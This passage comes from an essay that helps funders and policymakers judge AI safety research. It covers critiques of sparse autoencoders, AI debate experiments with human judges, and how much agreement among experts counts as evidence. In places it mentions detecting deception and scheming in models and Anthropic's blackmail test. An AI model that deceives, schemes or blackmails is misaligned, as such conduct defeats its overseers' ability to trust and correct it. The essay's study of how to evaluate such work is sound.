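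Other groups got similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with simple methods on 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belonged to a basketball player. They included difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels, and autoencoders did not consistently do better. The same team had published a more favourable account a few months earlier, and acknowledged in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that its results had become "substantially more negative". Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research on detecting deceptive behaviour, in which linear probes again did better. This result is directly relevant to the grant-maker's proposal.

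In March 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it was giving lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. It suspected that the field had over-invested in them, though it did not call them useless.

Sam Marks, who had himself built methods on sparse autoencoders, disputed what the experiment had tested. He argued that even an autoencoder that broke down a model's activity perfectly might not produce a better detector, because relying on a few understandable concepts does not guarantee that a detector will generalise better. He thought the result was stronger evidence against the usefulness of interpretability in general than against autoencoders. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the team had changed its priorities because of a combination of failures, including known flaws in autoencoders and the difficulty of finding any task where they clearly outperformed other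 methods.

Marks seems right that this one experiment could not show whether the autoencoders had found the model's concepts. The reply is also reasonable, since a funder paying for a detector mainly needs to know which detector works. A linear probe also reads the model's internal activity, so its near-perfect score suggests that detectors based on that activity can work well, at least for harmful requests. The result also suggests that the grant-maker should not pay for a more elaborate tool until somebody has shown that it beats a linear probe.

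### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. They reasoned that if the usual scores reward an autoencoder for learning the right features, one that cannot learn them should score much worse.

They built three such baselines. In the first, the decoder's directions were random and fixed throughout training. In the second, the directions started random and could move only a limited distance. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so chance largely determined which passages activated each feature. The rest of each autoencoder was trained as usual. The main experiments used one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with 73,728 features per autoencoder.

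They measured interpretability much as Heap and colleagues did, by having a language model predict from a feature's description whether a passage would activate the feature. Their probing test measured how well a single feature could identify a concept such as a person's profession. A third test, causal editing, involved changing one fact while leaving related ones alone. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

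The paper's headline comparison is 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures take the best baseline for each test, and no one baseline did well on everything, as the detailed scores for one common design show:

| Autoencoder | Share of variation reconstructed | Probing | Causal editing |
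|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two layers of Gemma and one of another model, full training had a statistically significant advantage over the baselines in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 causal editing comparisons. Saying that the baselines "match" full training therefore overstates their results. Their scores were still close, which is a problem for anyone who treated these scores as proof that an autoencoder had found real concepts.

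The second baseline is also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A direction within that limit can still have a similarity of up to about 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to its starting point, so the baseline could still learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers that maximum to about 0.3. Probing scores then fell slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64, and causal editing scores fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

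Suppose the grant-maker judges that an autoencoder that has found the model's real concepts has a 90% chance of scoring at least 0.85 on interpretability, and that one that hasn't has a 75% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so a score that high raises her probability that the autoencoder has found real concepts from 50% to only about 55%. Before she knew about the baselines, she might have put the second figure at 10%. The ratio would then have been 9, and the same score would have raised her probability from 50% to 90%.

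### When the right answer is known

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and mixed about 20 of them into each example, with some directions appearing far more often than others. They trained four designs of autoencoder on the data, giving each the correct number of features.

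All four autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%, and 99.9% in an easier version of the test where every feature was equally common. Its advantage did not carry over to real language models, where partly random versions of TopK again scored close to the trained one.

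Concepts occurred independently in this data but tend to occur together in real models, so the percentages may not carry over. The general pattern does match results from Claude, in which Templeton and colleagues found features for chemical elements that people often write about but not for rarer ones. A plan to deceive may also be rare in the autoencoder's training data, so failing to find a feature for it is poor evidence that the model has no such plan.

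### Testing the tests

All these comparisons rely on scores, and the scores can be faulty. In May 2026, Chanin audited the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two of the tests failed badly because their scores could fall as an autoencoder received more training, which would imply that an untrained one is better. One of the two measures how well researchers can remove an unwanted association, such as the one between doctors and men, by switching features off. On artificial data, Chanin built a perfect autoencoder directly from the true features, and this test ranked it below 11 of 35 ordinary ones.

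Korznikov and colleagues used neither of these tests, but other parts of the audit affect their results. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder to see how much the score varied by chance. On the usual single-feature probing test, which draws on five datasets, the scores of two autoencoders tested once each would have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The headline probing gap in Korznikov and colleagues' results was 0.03. They averaged over three runs, which makes smaller gaps detectable, but the audit shows that this gap is close to the size of chance variation.

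Chanin also found that, on artificial data, probing scores tended to rise with an autoencoder's true quality. In one version of the test, however, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99, although their true quality varied considerably. Scores that close together cannot separate good autoencoders from mediocre ones, and may not separate trained autoencoders from partly random ones either. The audit therefore supports Korznikov and colleagues' main conclusion, that the scores cannot establish that an autoencoder is good. It undercuts the stronger conclusion that trained autoencoders are no better than random ones, which Korznikov and colleagues do not draw. They describe their paper as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders.

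The most reliable test in the audit was a version of probing that uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. Defenders of sparse autoencoders therefore have a better way to show progress, based on the critics' experiment.

### Looking for unknown concepts

Defenders mainly reply that critics have tested autoencoders on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that in the studies with negative results, the researchers chose a concept in advance and then tested whether the tool could detect it or make a model express it. Simple methods do this well. A linear probe learns from labelled examples of the concept, and someone who wants a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge can prompt it to. An autoencoder is at a disadvantage because its reconstruction always loses some information from the original activity.

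Defenders of sparse autoencoders argue that the method's strength is finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. For example, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on news headlines and find which of its features predict how many people click. Those features might correspond to headlines about protest, or headlines that tell readers what to do. A linear probe cannot produce such a list, because somebody has to name the concept first.

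This reply fits the evidence well. Smith and colleagues had the same experience when a feature led them to the stray question marks in their data, and they still recommend autoencoders for exploring puzzling behaviour. The random baselines also matter less for this use, because a researcher who gets an idea about headlines from an autoencoder can test it on new headlines, whether or not the feature matches a concept the language model uses.

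But the claim that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovery also needs to be tested against a baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found misleading patterns in datasets about as well with simple methods as with sparse autoencoders, and Marks reported that searching a model's training data by meaning was a strong alternative in an auditing exercise. The discovery claim has held up partly because fewer people have tested it against alternatives. Peng and colleagues rely on the headline study as one of their two main examples, and Movva was an author of both papers.

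Some of the original claims have held up better than others. Anthropic's raters did find features easier to interpret than neurons, but this is no longer good evidence that features are the units in which the model works. Forcing a feature up or down does change what a model writes, but prompting does this better, according to a comparison by Wu and colleagues that Peng and colleagues summarise. There is little support left for the hope that autoencoders could provide a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts. Smith and colleagues thought that autoencoders were "far from achieving this", and even Marks, who defends the method, was happy to treat it as a sophisticated way of sorting activity into clusters.

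### What an outsider could have asked in 2024

If the grant-maker had received a proposal based on sparse autoencoders in summer 2024, soon after the Golden Gate Bridge result, she could have asked three questions without understanding the formula.

**Was there a random baseline?** An honest answer would have been yes, on a one-layer model, with the results judged by eye. A funder could then have asked whether anyone had run the same baseline on a model of the size in the proposal and scored the results. Heap and colleagues did this within months, on open models, so a funder could have paid for it as a first step.

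Funders can ask whether a simpler method did as well as the autoencoder. The published comparison was with single neurons, which almost everyone already thought were hard to interpret. A better comparison would have been with the method people would use if autoencoders did not exist. For detecting harmful requests, that method is a linear probe. For making a model talk about a bridge, it is a prompt asking it to, which a non-specialist could have thought of without help.

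**Did anyone outside the group repeat it?** Other teams did, which would have been reassuring but somewhat misleading. Another team had independently found interpretable features in small models in 2023, and researchers soon trained autoencoders on GPT-4 and on Google's Gemma models. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, from April 2024, reports that a single feature for anger steered a model better than an existing technique, though results for weddings were more mixed. These teams confirmed that the method produces features that people can label. But a partly random autoencoder also produces such features, so repeating the observation did not help to explain it. She would have needed a replication that included the missing control.

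She could also have asked for a narrower kind of replication, in which the same team retrains the same autoencoder from a different random start. Only about 30% of the features reappear, according to a study by Paulo and Belrose that Chanin cites. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that each feature is a fixed part of the language model.

Some researchers now routinely include these checks. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives results over five training runs and 113 probing tasks, and *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares five trained autoencoders with five that have random decoders. The grant-maker can reasonably expect the same of a $20 million programme to detect deception. She could release the first payment for a comparison between the proposed tool, a linear probe trained on the same examples,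 and a version of the tool with its main parts left random. The comparison would use deceptions written by a different group, and the sceptical researcher could choose the baselines.

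## How well non-specialists judge rival arguments

A non-specialist can learn only so much by asking about tests and controls. Eventually the grant-maker will hear her two researchers argue about what the results mean and have to judge their arguments. These arguments are the first source of evidence on Goldman's list. He thinks a listener can learn from them in two ways, one of which works even when she cannot check what the experts say.

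### Following an argument and watching a debate

Goldman calls the first way direct argumentative justification. The listener accepts a conclusion because she has good reason to believe the argument's premises and to think they support it. Suppose the sceptical researcher argues that the proposed tool adds almost nothing, because it caught 18 of 20 deceptions and a method using only the model's text caught 17. If the scores are public, the grant-maker can check both numbers. The other researcher then replies that the 20 deceptions were too easy to separate the two methods. The grant-maker understands the reply but has no idea whether it is right. Goldman points out that non-specialists are badly placed to judge both whether evidence is true and how strongly it supports a conclusion.

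With indirect argumentative justification, the listener first judges which expert probably knows more about the question, then infers that this expert is more likely to be right. The main sign of greater knowledge is what Goldman calls dialectical superiority. One expert has a rebuttal whenever the other offers evidence, but the other has no answer to her evidence. The listener cannot tell whether the rebuttals are any good, but greater knowledge would explain why one expert always has them. Both inferences can fail, so Goldman treats dialectical superiority as only suggestive.

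A likelihood ratio can show roughly how much an unanswered objection counts against an expert. Suppose experts who are right leave a serious objection unanswered in 20% of exchanges with rivals, and experts who are wrong do so in 50%. The ratio is then 0.4, so an unanswered objection lowers the probability that the expert is right from, say, 50% to about 29%. This is useful evidence, but a single good experiment could easily outweigh it.

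It is harder to judge a real dispute by counting which objections each side answered. In the dispute over sparse autoencoders, both sides answered almost every objection. When critics showed that a linear probe was better at detecting harmful requests, defenders replied that the method's real strength was finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. This answered the objection, but the defenders were no longer claiming that the method was a better detector. An outsider who only counted replies would conclude that neither side had won. She would learn more by writing down what each side claimed at the start and checking whether it was claiming less by the end.

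Goldman mentions quickness and smoothness as further signs of expertise, but warns against relying on them. An expert who replies at once may have considered the objection before, or may be a practised debater or a well-coached witness. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argues that a witness's manner is an especially bad guide when people will pay a lot for a convincing witness. The philosopher Neil Levy also worries about polished debaters. A company with a stake in proposed legislation can afford to coach its witness. Even dialectical superiority is easy to fake in a live hearing, since someone who raises 20 weak objections in ten minutes can be sure that some will go unanswered.

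### Experts as advisers

If the grant-maker decides that one researcher is the better informed, she still has to decide what to do with his opinion. On one view, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski adapted from Joseph Raz's work on political authority, his word should replace her own reasons on the subject, because if he is right more often than she is, she only adds mistakes by second-guessing him. Zagzebski compares people with rats in experiments where a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. The rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time, while people choose green on about 75% of trials and are right only 62.5% of the time.

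Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects the view that an expert's word should replace all of a listener's other reasons. A listener could be right as often as someone who always defers by giving the expert's word a great deal of weight, without setting her other evidence aside. She could be right more often by following the expert except when what he says is very doubtful. The view also gives no guidance when two authorities contradict each other, because each one's word is supposed to replace all her other reasons, including any she has for preferring one of them.

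Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers. The listener weighs an adviser's testimony as one piece of evidence alongside everything else she knows, as jurors do with expert witnesses from both sides. An adviser should also give reasons. Lackey's example is a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying on a competent colleague's word without having seen the test results. The diagnosis is correct, and the specialist may know that it is, but Lackey thinks she should not simply assert it, because she couldn't answer questions about it.

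Witnesses on AI often pass on results they have only heard about. A committee can usually detect this by asking how the experiment worked. If the witness can't explain it, the result may still be right, but the committee should hear from someone closer to the work.

Lackey is more optimistic than Goldman about finding good experts in a divided field. She says that even if she can't tell which expert is more reliable, she can tell which one explains things clearly, listens well and is open-minded. That is true, but a clear explanation can be wrong, and Goldman's warning about polish applies to clarity too. Lackey also requires an adviser to be reliable, which outsiders have trouble judging. The duty to answer challenges seems more useful than the virtues of a good teacher, since the rival expert can say whether the answers were good.

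### People who judged debates

Some of the most relevant experiments on how well non-specialists judge rival arguments come from AI safety research. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed supervising advanced AI systems by having two of them argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The judge knows less than the debaters, much like a non-specialist listening to two experts.

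Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of those views. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. In the debate condition, two copies of the AI model GPT-4o argued for and against the claim over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In the other condition, a single copy, acting as a consultant, argued for one answer that the researchers picked at random. Each condition had 448 sessions.

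Overall, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a lone consultant slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. The two groups of judges differed:

| Judges | Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Lone consultant | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Lone consultant | 59.3% | 64.3% |

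Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Its advantage over the consultant was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2), although a caption in the paper marks it as significant.

Debate helped the mainstream judges mainly by making them less likely to abandon a right answer. They did so in 8.6% of sessions with a debate, compared with 22.9% with the consultant. They moved from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15.5% of sessions under either condition.

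Finding one expert convincing was also only weak evidence that the expert was right. When the consultant disagreed with a judge's first answer, it changed the judge's mind 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. Being persuaded therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, which would raise a 50% probability that the consultant was right to about 60%.

This was a harsh test of consultants, since they were wrong in 230 of the 448 sessions. Judges were correct 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when the consultant was wrong. If judges responded the same way to a more reliable consultant, one who was right about 70% of the time would have led them to the correct answer as often as debate did. A non-specialist with one dependable expert may therefore not need a debate. But someone who hears only one of two disagreeing experts, and has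 no reason to prefer that one, is in roughly the same position as these judges.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with 507 people and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Each person judged only one session, so nobody could improve with practice.

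People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a lone consultant it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, though people became more confident. The gain from debate is large, but it started below the 50% that guessing would produce, and people still got more than four in ten questions wrong afterward. The two groups' final scores were only nine points apart, and the percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, so chance could produce that gap.

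Carro and colleagues also found that voting in small groups, with more weight for more confident members, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Groups that talked for up to ten minutes after reading a debate did not improve, with 63.0% right before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A board could therefore ask its members to read both sides and record their votes before anyone speaks.

A grant-maker could give both researchers' arguments to an AI model and ask it who won. Carro and colleagues tested this too, using models weaker than the debater, and got mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models' scores were high before the debates probably because the facts were in their training data, which would help less with a dispute about a new experiment. None of the models was among the best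 available by late 2026, and a stronger one might judge better. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o judged debates about as accurately as people did, and did better when given a particular person's background and beliefs.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that the way an argument is presented can still sway people who judge written debates, whichever side is right, and that confident judges were no more accurate than others. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiments, where 74% of the most confident judgments were right, compared with 61% of all judgments. Because these results are inconsistent, a board member's certainty should not count for much.

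### Guessing which findings will hold up

Funders often have only a description of a study, with no debate to watch. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology to predict whether 27 prominent findings, which large replication projects had already tested, would replicate. People who read only a short description of each study were right 59% of the time.

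Another group, of 110 people, also saw how strong the original evidence was, and got 67% right. The researchers expressed the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio calculated from a study's data, and explained it in words. For example, they described a Bayes factor of 4.6 as moderate evidence. Adding this number and a plain explanation improved accuracy by about eight percentage points among people who could not have calculated the number themselves.

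One test of whether training helps is *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci and colleagues, 2025), which compared 88 beginners, nearly all undergraduates, with 98 more experienced people, mostly graduate students and researchers. Participants privately estimated how likely each claim was to replicate, saw the estimates and reasons of others in their group, discussed them, and revised their own estimates. Other researchers repeated 29 of the studies with samples large enough to give a clear answer.

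The beginners classified 69% of the claims correctly and the experienced group 61%. The two groups scored almost the same on a second measure, which accounts for how close each probability was to the outcome. Marcoci and colleagues had predicted the experienced group would do better. Scores on a quiz about statistics and research methods did not predict accuracy either.

These figures make both groups look more skilled than they were. Of the 29 claims, 19 replicated, so a person who said "yes" every time would have scored 66%. The participants' estimates were only weakly related to which claims replicated, and with so few claims the relationship could have been due to chance. The study is also poor evidence that expertise is useless, because the experienced participants knew about research methods in general but were not specialists in the subjects, which included humour in Italy during lockdown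 and the severity of COVID-19 among older Mexican adults. Prediction markets among researchers have done better in other studies.

### Disputes without an answer key

In all these experiments, the researchers could score people against a known answer. The COVID-19 debaters could cite relevant journal articles. When specialists disagree about whether a model schemes, there may be no such article, and the truth may lie between the two positions. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. In earlier experiments they review, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they had not fully read. Longer debates worked better than a lone consultant when the debaters could draw on a text hidden from the judge. In AI safety, debate should therefore help most with questions that can be checked against a record, such as what the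 instructions were, how many runs there were and how a baseline scored. It can help less with judging what the results mean for future systems.

The debaters in the two main experiments were also evenly matched, since the same model argued both sides. Human experts differ in how well they argue, and they choose their side, often years before the hearing. Their choice gives a judge some information that random assignment wouldn't, but it also means the better speaker may be on the wrong side every time.

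The psychology results probably carry over less well. People have a lifetime's experience of other people, which gives them some sense of which findings about behaviour are plausible. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* quotes Hoogeveen and colleagues' conclusion that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate. Hardly anyone has comparable experience of neural networks. The surprising discovery that random networks produce readable features cast doubt on the intuitive assumption that such features reflect what a network has learned. A non-specialist's hunch about an interpretability result may be little better than chance.

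Telling non-specialists how strong the evidence is seems more likely to help in AI safety too, because they don't need intuition about the subject to use it. But this only works if the study measured the right thing. Sparse autoencoders' high interpretability scores meant little, for example, because partly random versions scored nearly as high. Statements about the strength of evidence in this field should therefore include the baseline's score alongside the main one.

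### A written exchange

The evidence for hearing both sides is fairly good. The case for doing so in writing is weaker, since none of these experiments compared written arguments with spoken ones. It rests mostly on Goldman's warning about quickness and charm, which a written exchange hides. Writing also gives each expert time to answer, so a missing answer is better evidence that the expert has none. And it leaves a record that a non-specialist can check for an answer to each objection.

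The adviser has three weeks before the vote, which is enough time for one exchange. He could ask each scientist for two pages stating the main claim, the evidence for it, and the result that would most damage it. Each would then get a few days to answer the other's pages. A strict length limit would stop either from winning just by writing more. For every experiment they rely on, he could ask for the number of runs, the result with its margin of error, and what happened in the control condition. If both scientists agree on those figures, he can put them in a single table and limit the argument to what the figures mean.

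He could then list the objections, mark each one as answered, conceded or ignored, and ask the scientist who raised it whether the answer was adequate. The scientist will often say no, which should count for more if he points to something on the record, such as a missing control, than if he only repeats that his rival is wrong. If several of the committee's staff will read the exchange, half should start with one scientist and half with the other. Carro and colleagues varied the order of the arguments in the same way, to keep it from favouring one side.

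## What agreement among experts shows

Suppose ten more scientists write to the adviser's committee to support the one who says that the experiments demonstrate a danger, and nobody writes in support of the other. Goldman counts agreement among experts as evidence, but he argues that the extra ten may add nothing. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from hearing theirs. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if all four got it from the same place.

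### Why an echo adds nothing

Goldman proves this with the likelihood ratio. Call the claim H. Let X mean that the first expert believes H, and Y that the second does. The first expert's opinion has this ratio:

P(X, if H) ÷ P(X, if not H)

The chance that both experts believe H is the chance that the first does, multiplied by the chance that the second does given that the first does. The ratio for the pair therefore splits into two parts:

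[P(X, if H) ÷ P(X, if not H)] × [P(Y, if X and H) ÷ P(Y, if X and not H)]

The left-hand part is the first expert's ratio again, and the right-hand part is everything the second expert adds. If the second expert blindly follows the first, they will believe H whether or not it is true, so both probabilities on the right are 1 and their ratio is 1.

For example, suppose the first scientist has a 60% chance of backing the claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so the ratio is 3. Each scientist who always repeats the first one's view multiplies the ratio by 1, so it is still 3 after ten of them. A scientist who follows the first only 40% of the time also adds no evidence if that percentage is the same whether the claim is true or false.

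Now suppose the second scientist investigates separately and has the same 60% and 20% chances whatever the first one concluded. The right-hand part is then also 3, so the two opinions together have a ratio of 9. If the adviser starts at even odds, one such opinion raises his confidence to 75% and two raise it to 90%. Philosophers call this conditional independence: the two opinions are linked only because both depend on whether the claim is true. Two good scientists will still often agree, because both tend to be right.

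Many real cases lie in between. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student who copies a classmate's answer but has a 50% chance of catching a mistake. A scientist who checked a colleague's work this well, and never rejected a correct result, would agree 100% of the time when the colleague was right and 50% of the time when the colleague was wrong. The ratio of these two rates is 2, so the total doubles from 3 to 6.

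If the adviser treated all eleven scientists as independent, he would multiply 3 by itself eleven times and get a ratio of about 177,000, or near certainty. If the ten letters only repeat one scientist's view, he should stay at 75%. A majority can also have the weaker evidence. Suppose one scientist investigates a claim and supports it, four others support it because the first does, and two more reject it after separate investigations that are just as good. The five supporters together provide a ratio of 3 in favour and the two opponents provide a ratio of 9 against, so from even odds the adviser should give the claim a 25% chance.

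### Coady's objection

The philosopher David Coady thinks Goldman is too quick to dismiss followers. In *When experts disagree* (2007), he accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that dependent opinions can still add something. People usually have reasons for following one expert rather than another, and those reasons can be good. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, recount his example of people who trust a weather forecaster because they know the forecaster's record. These people may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at predicting the weather.

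Coady calls this ability meta-expertise. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for the conclusion that people are warming the planet, Coady argues, their choice of whom to rely on would be evidence for it. Alexandra (2014) finds this argument persuasive in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*. AI researchers who have not repeated an experiment may likewise know which teams are careful.

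Suppose the adviser thinks a scientist is equally likely to be good or useless. A good one would back the claim 90% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false, while a useless one would back it half the time either way. On average, the scientist would back the claim 70% of the time if it is true and 30% if it is false, so the scientist's support is about 2.3 times as likely if the claim is true. Then a colleague who has not seen the data endorses the scientist's conclusion. She endorses good scientists 90% of the time and useless ones 30% of the time. Her endorsement makes it more likely that the scientist is good, so the two opinions together are 4 times as likely if the claim is true.

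More endorsements of this kind would raise the ratio further, but never above 9, which is the ratio the adviser would assign to the scientist's statement if he were sure the scientist was good. Separate investigations could raise the ratio above 9.

Coady takes cases like this to refute Goldman's principle, but Barnett's account suggests a better reading. On his view, a second opinion adds nothing if an outsider could have predicted it with certainty from the first. The colleague's endorsement counts because she might have withheld it. If the adviser already knew that she trusted the scientist and would repeat whatever the scientist concluded, her trust would still be evidence, but her letter about this particular claim would add nothing to it. The colleague who might have withheld her endorsement is not an echo in Goldman's terms, since she is more likely to agree when the claim is true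 than when it is false. Goldman's algebra therefore still holds, but Coady is right that fewer followers are pure echoes than the guru example suggests.

The adviser therefore learns the most from letters he would not have expected. A letter from someone who has criticised the scientist's earlier work should count for more than one from a regular collaborator.

### How independent are safety researchers?

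People's judgments can also be dependent even if they have never met. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken from the way it walks, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. Dawn uses an equally good method based on how the chicken moves its head. If the millions say male and Dawn says female, the chicken is equally likely to be either, because everyone using the same method was bound to give the same answer.

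Teams working separately used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in neural networks. Their agreement added little evidence, because the method produces such features even from networks with random weights.

An outsider can trace many of the links that might lead researchers into the same mistake:

- The methods section of a paper names the data, models and code. A quirk in one popular open model, such as Google's Gemma-2-2B, could mislead every team that studies it.
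- Author lists give employers. Both of the best-known early papers on sparse autoencoders came from Anthropic.
- Acknowledgements often name funders. People on both sides of a dispute may have the same backer.
- Personal web pages and the sites of training programmes often name mentors.
- Reference lists show which founding papers a researcher relies on. Everyone who starts from the superposition hypothesis will share its errors if it is wrong.

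Researchers with a link of this kind can still judge a claim independently. The adviser should ask whether the link would make the second researcher likely to agree even if the claim were false. Two former students of the same mentor may be nearly independent if they test a claim on different models with their own controls, while researchers who have never met are not independent if they rely on the same faulty score.

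The grant-maker can ask each person who recommends the $20 million proposal whether they tested the tool themselves or read the team's results. If they tested it, she can ask which model and examples they used. She can also ask what they had said about the method before they saw this result. If five referees all read the same paper, their opinions rest on one experiment. Those opinions may still be useful, especially if a referee looked for mistakes and can say what they checked.

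### What surveys of researchers can show

Surveys collect opinions, usually in private, from people whom neither side picked. But whoever runs the survey still decides whom to ask, and most of those asked do not reply.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the 111 who responded (about 10%), about 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone who didn't respond disagreed, the share among all those invited would be about 8%, and if they all agreed, it would be about 98%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot rule them out.

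The average answer can also hide a split. Field asked people to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | All | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AI better at science than the best human scientists | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

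On the first statement, 43% of respondents agreed and the safety researchers strongly disagreed, so the near-neutral overall average doesn't show that researchers are unsure. The averages also depend on who is in the sample. Academics made up 66% of respondents and safety researchers 9%, so a survey with equal numbers of each would have produced a different "expert view" from the same opinions.

The safety researchers' column needs particular caution. Only about ten of the 111 participants (nine per cent) were safety researchers, and most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge. Every average in the column is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered. They may have read the same papers and learned from the same mentors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven people from different places.

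Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and others saw future AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. Answers to several questions tended to go together, so a person who agrees with the adviser's first scientist on five points may have only one reason for all five.

The least concerned respondents also knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic ideas better. That may help, but people who were already worried may have read more about the subject. The safety researchers were less familiar with some of the harder ideas in ordinary machine learning. It isn't obvious which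 group the adviser should treat as the experts, and he may need both to assess a claim about how an experiment worked.

### A ranking for funders

The grant-maker might prefer a survey directly about what to fund. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 did so, again about 10%. Respondents scored each area on how much solving its problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and on whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to measure an area's "promise", with a maximum of 25.

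Evaluating deception, scheming and related behaviour came third, with a score of 20.19. Some research on understanding models more deeply, including how to extract knowledge from a model, scored high on importance but not on progress for that money. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such work needs larger, multi-year programmes. This seems to support spending $20 million over three years on detecting deception from a model's internals.

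Respondents rated only the areas they knew, about five each on average. The score for evaluating deception came from four people. Three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, how abilities emerge as models grow, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had answered 3 instead, its score would have fallen from 5.00 to 4.33 and the area would have dropped from first place to fifth or lower. O'Brien and colleagues warn readers to treat the results as directional, but they also tell funders that the short-term priorities have "strong expert consensus".

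Another problem is that O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area, then asked them to rate areas in which they had expertise. Researchers tend to choose subjects they think are important and solvable, so it is unsurprising that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area highly on both measures. O'Brien and colleagues call this a strong signal for funders, but a grant-maker would learn more from how people in neighbouring areas rate a given area and what they would fund instead.

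Both surveys are also old for such a fast-moving field. O'Brien and colleagues stopped collecting answers in March 2025, two months before Anthropic described its blackmail test and well before much of the criticism of sparse autoencoders appeared.

### The International AI Safety Report as a panel

Members of a panel, unlike survey respondents, can see one another's reasons and argue about them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent example of a panel's work. Governments started the series after a summit in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The report's stated aim is to help policymakers who face an "evidence dilemma" about when to act.

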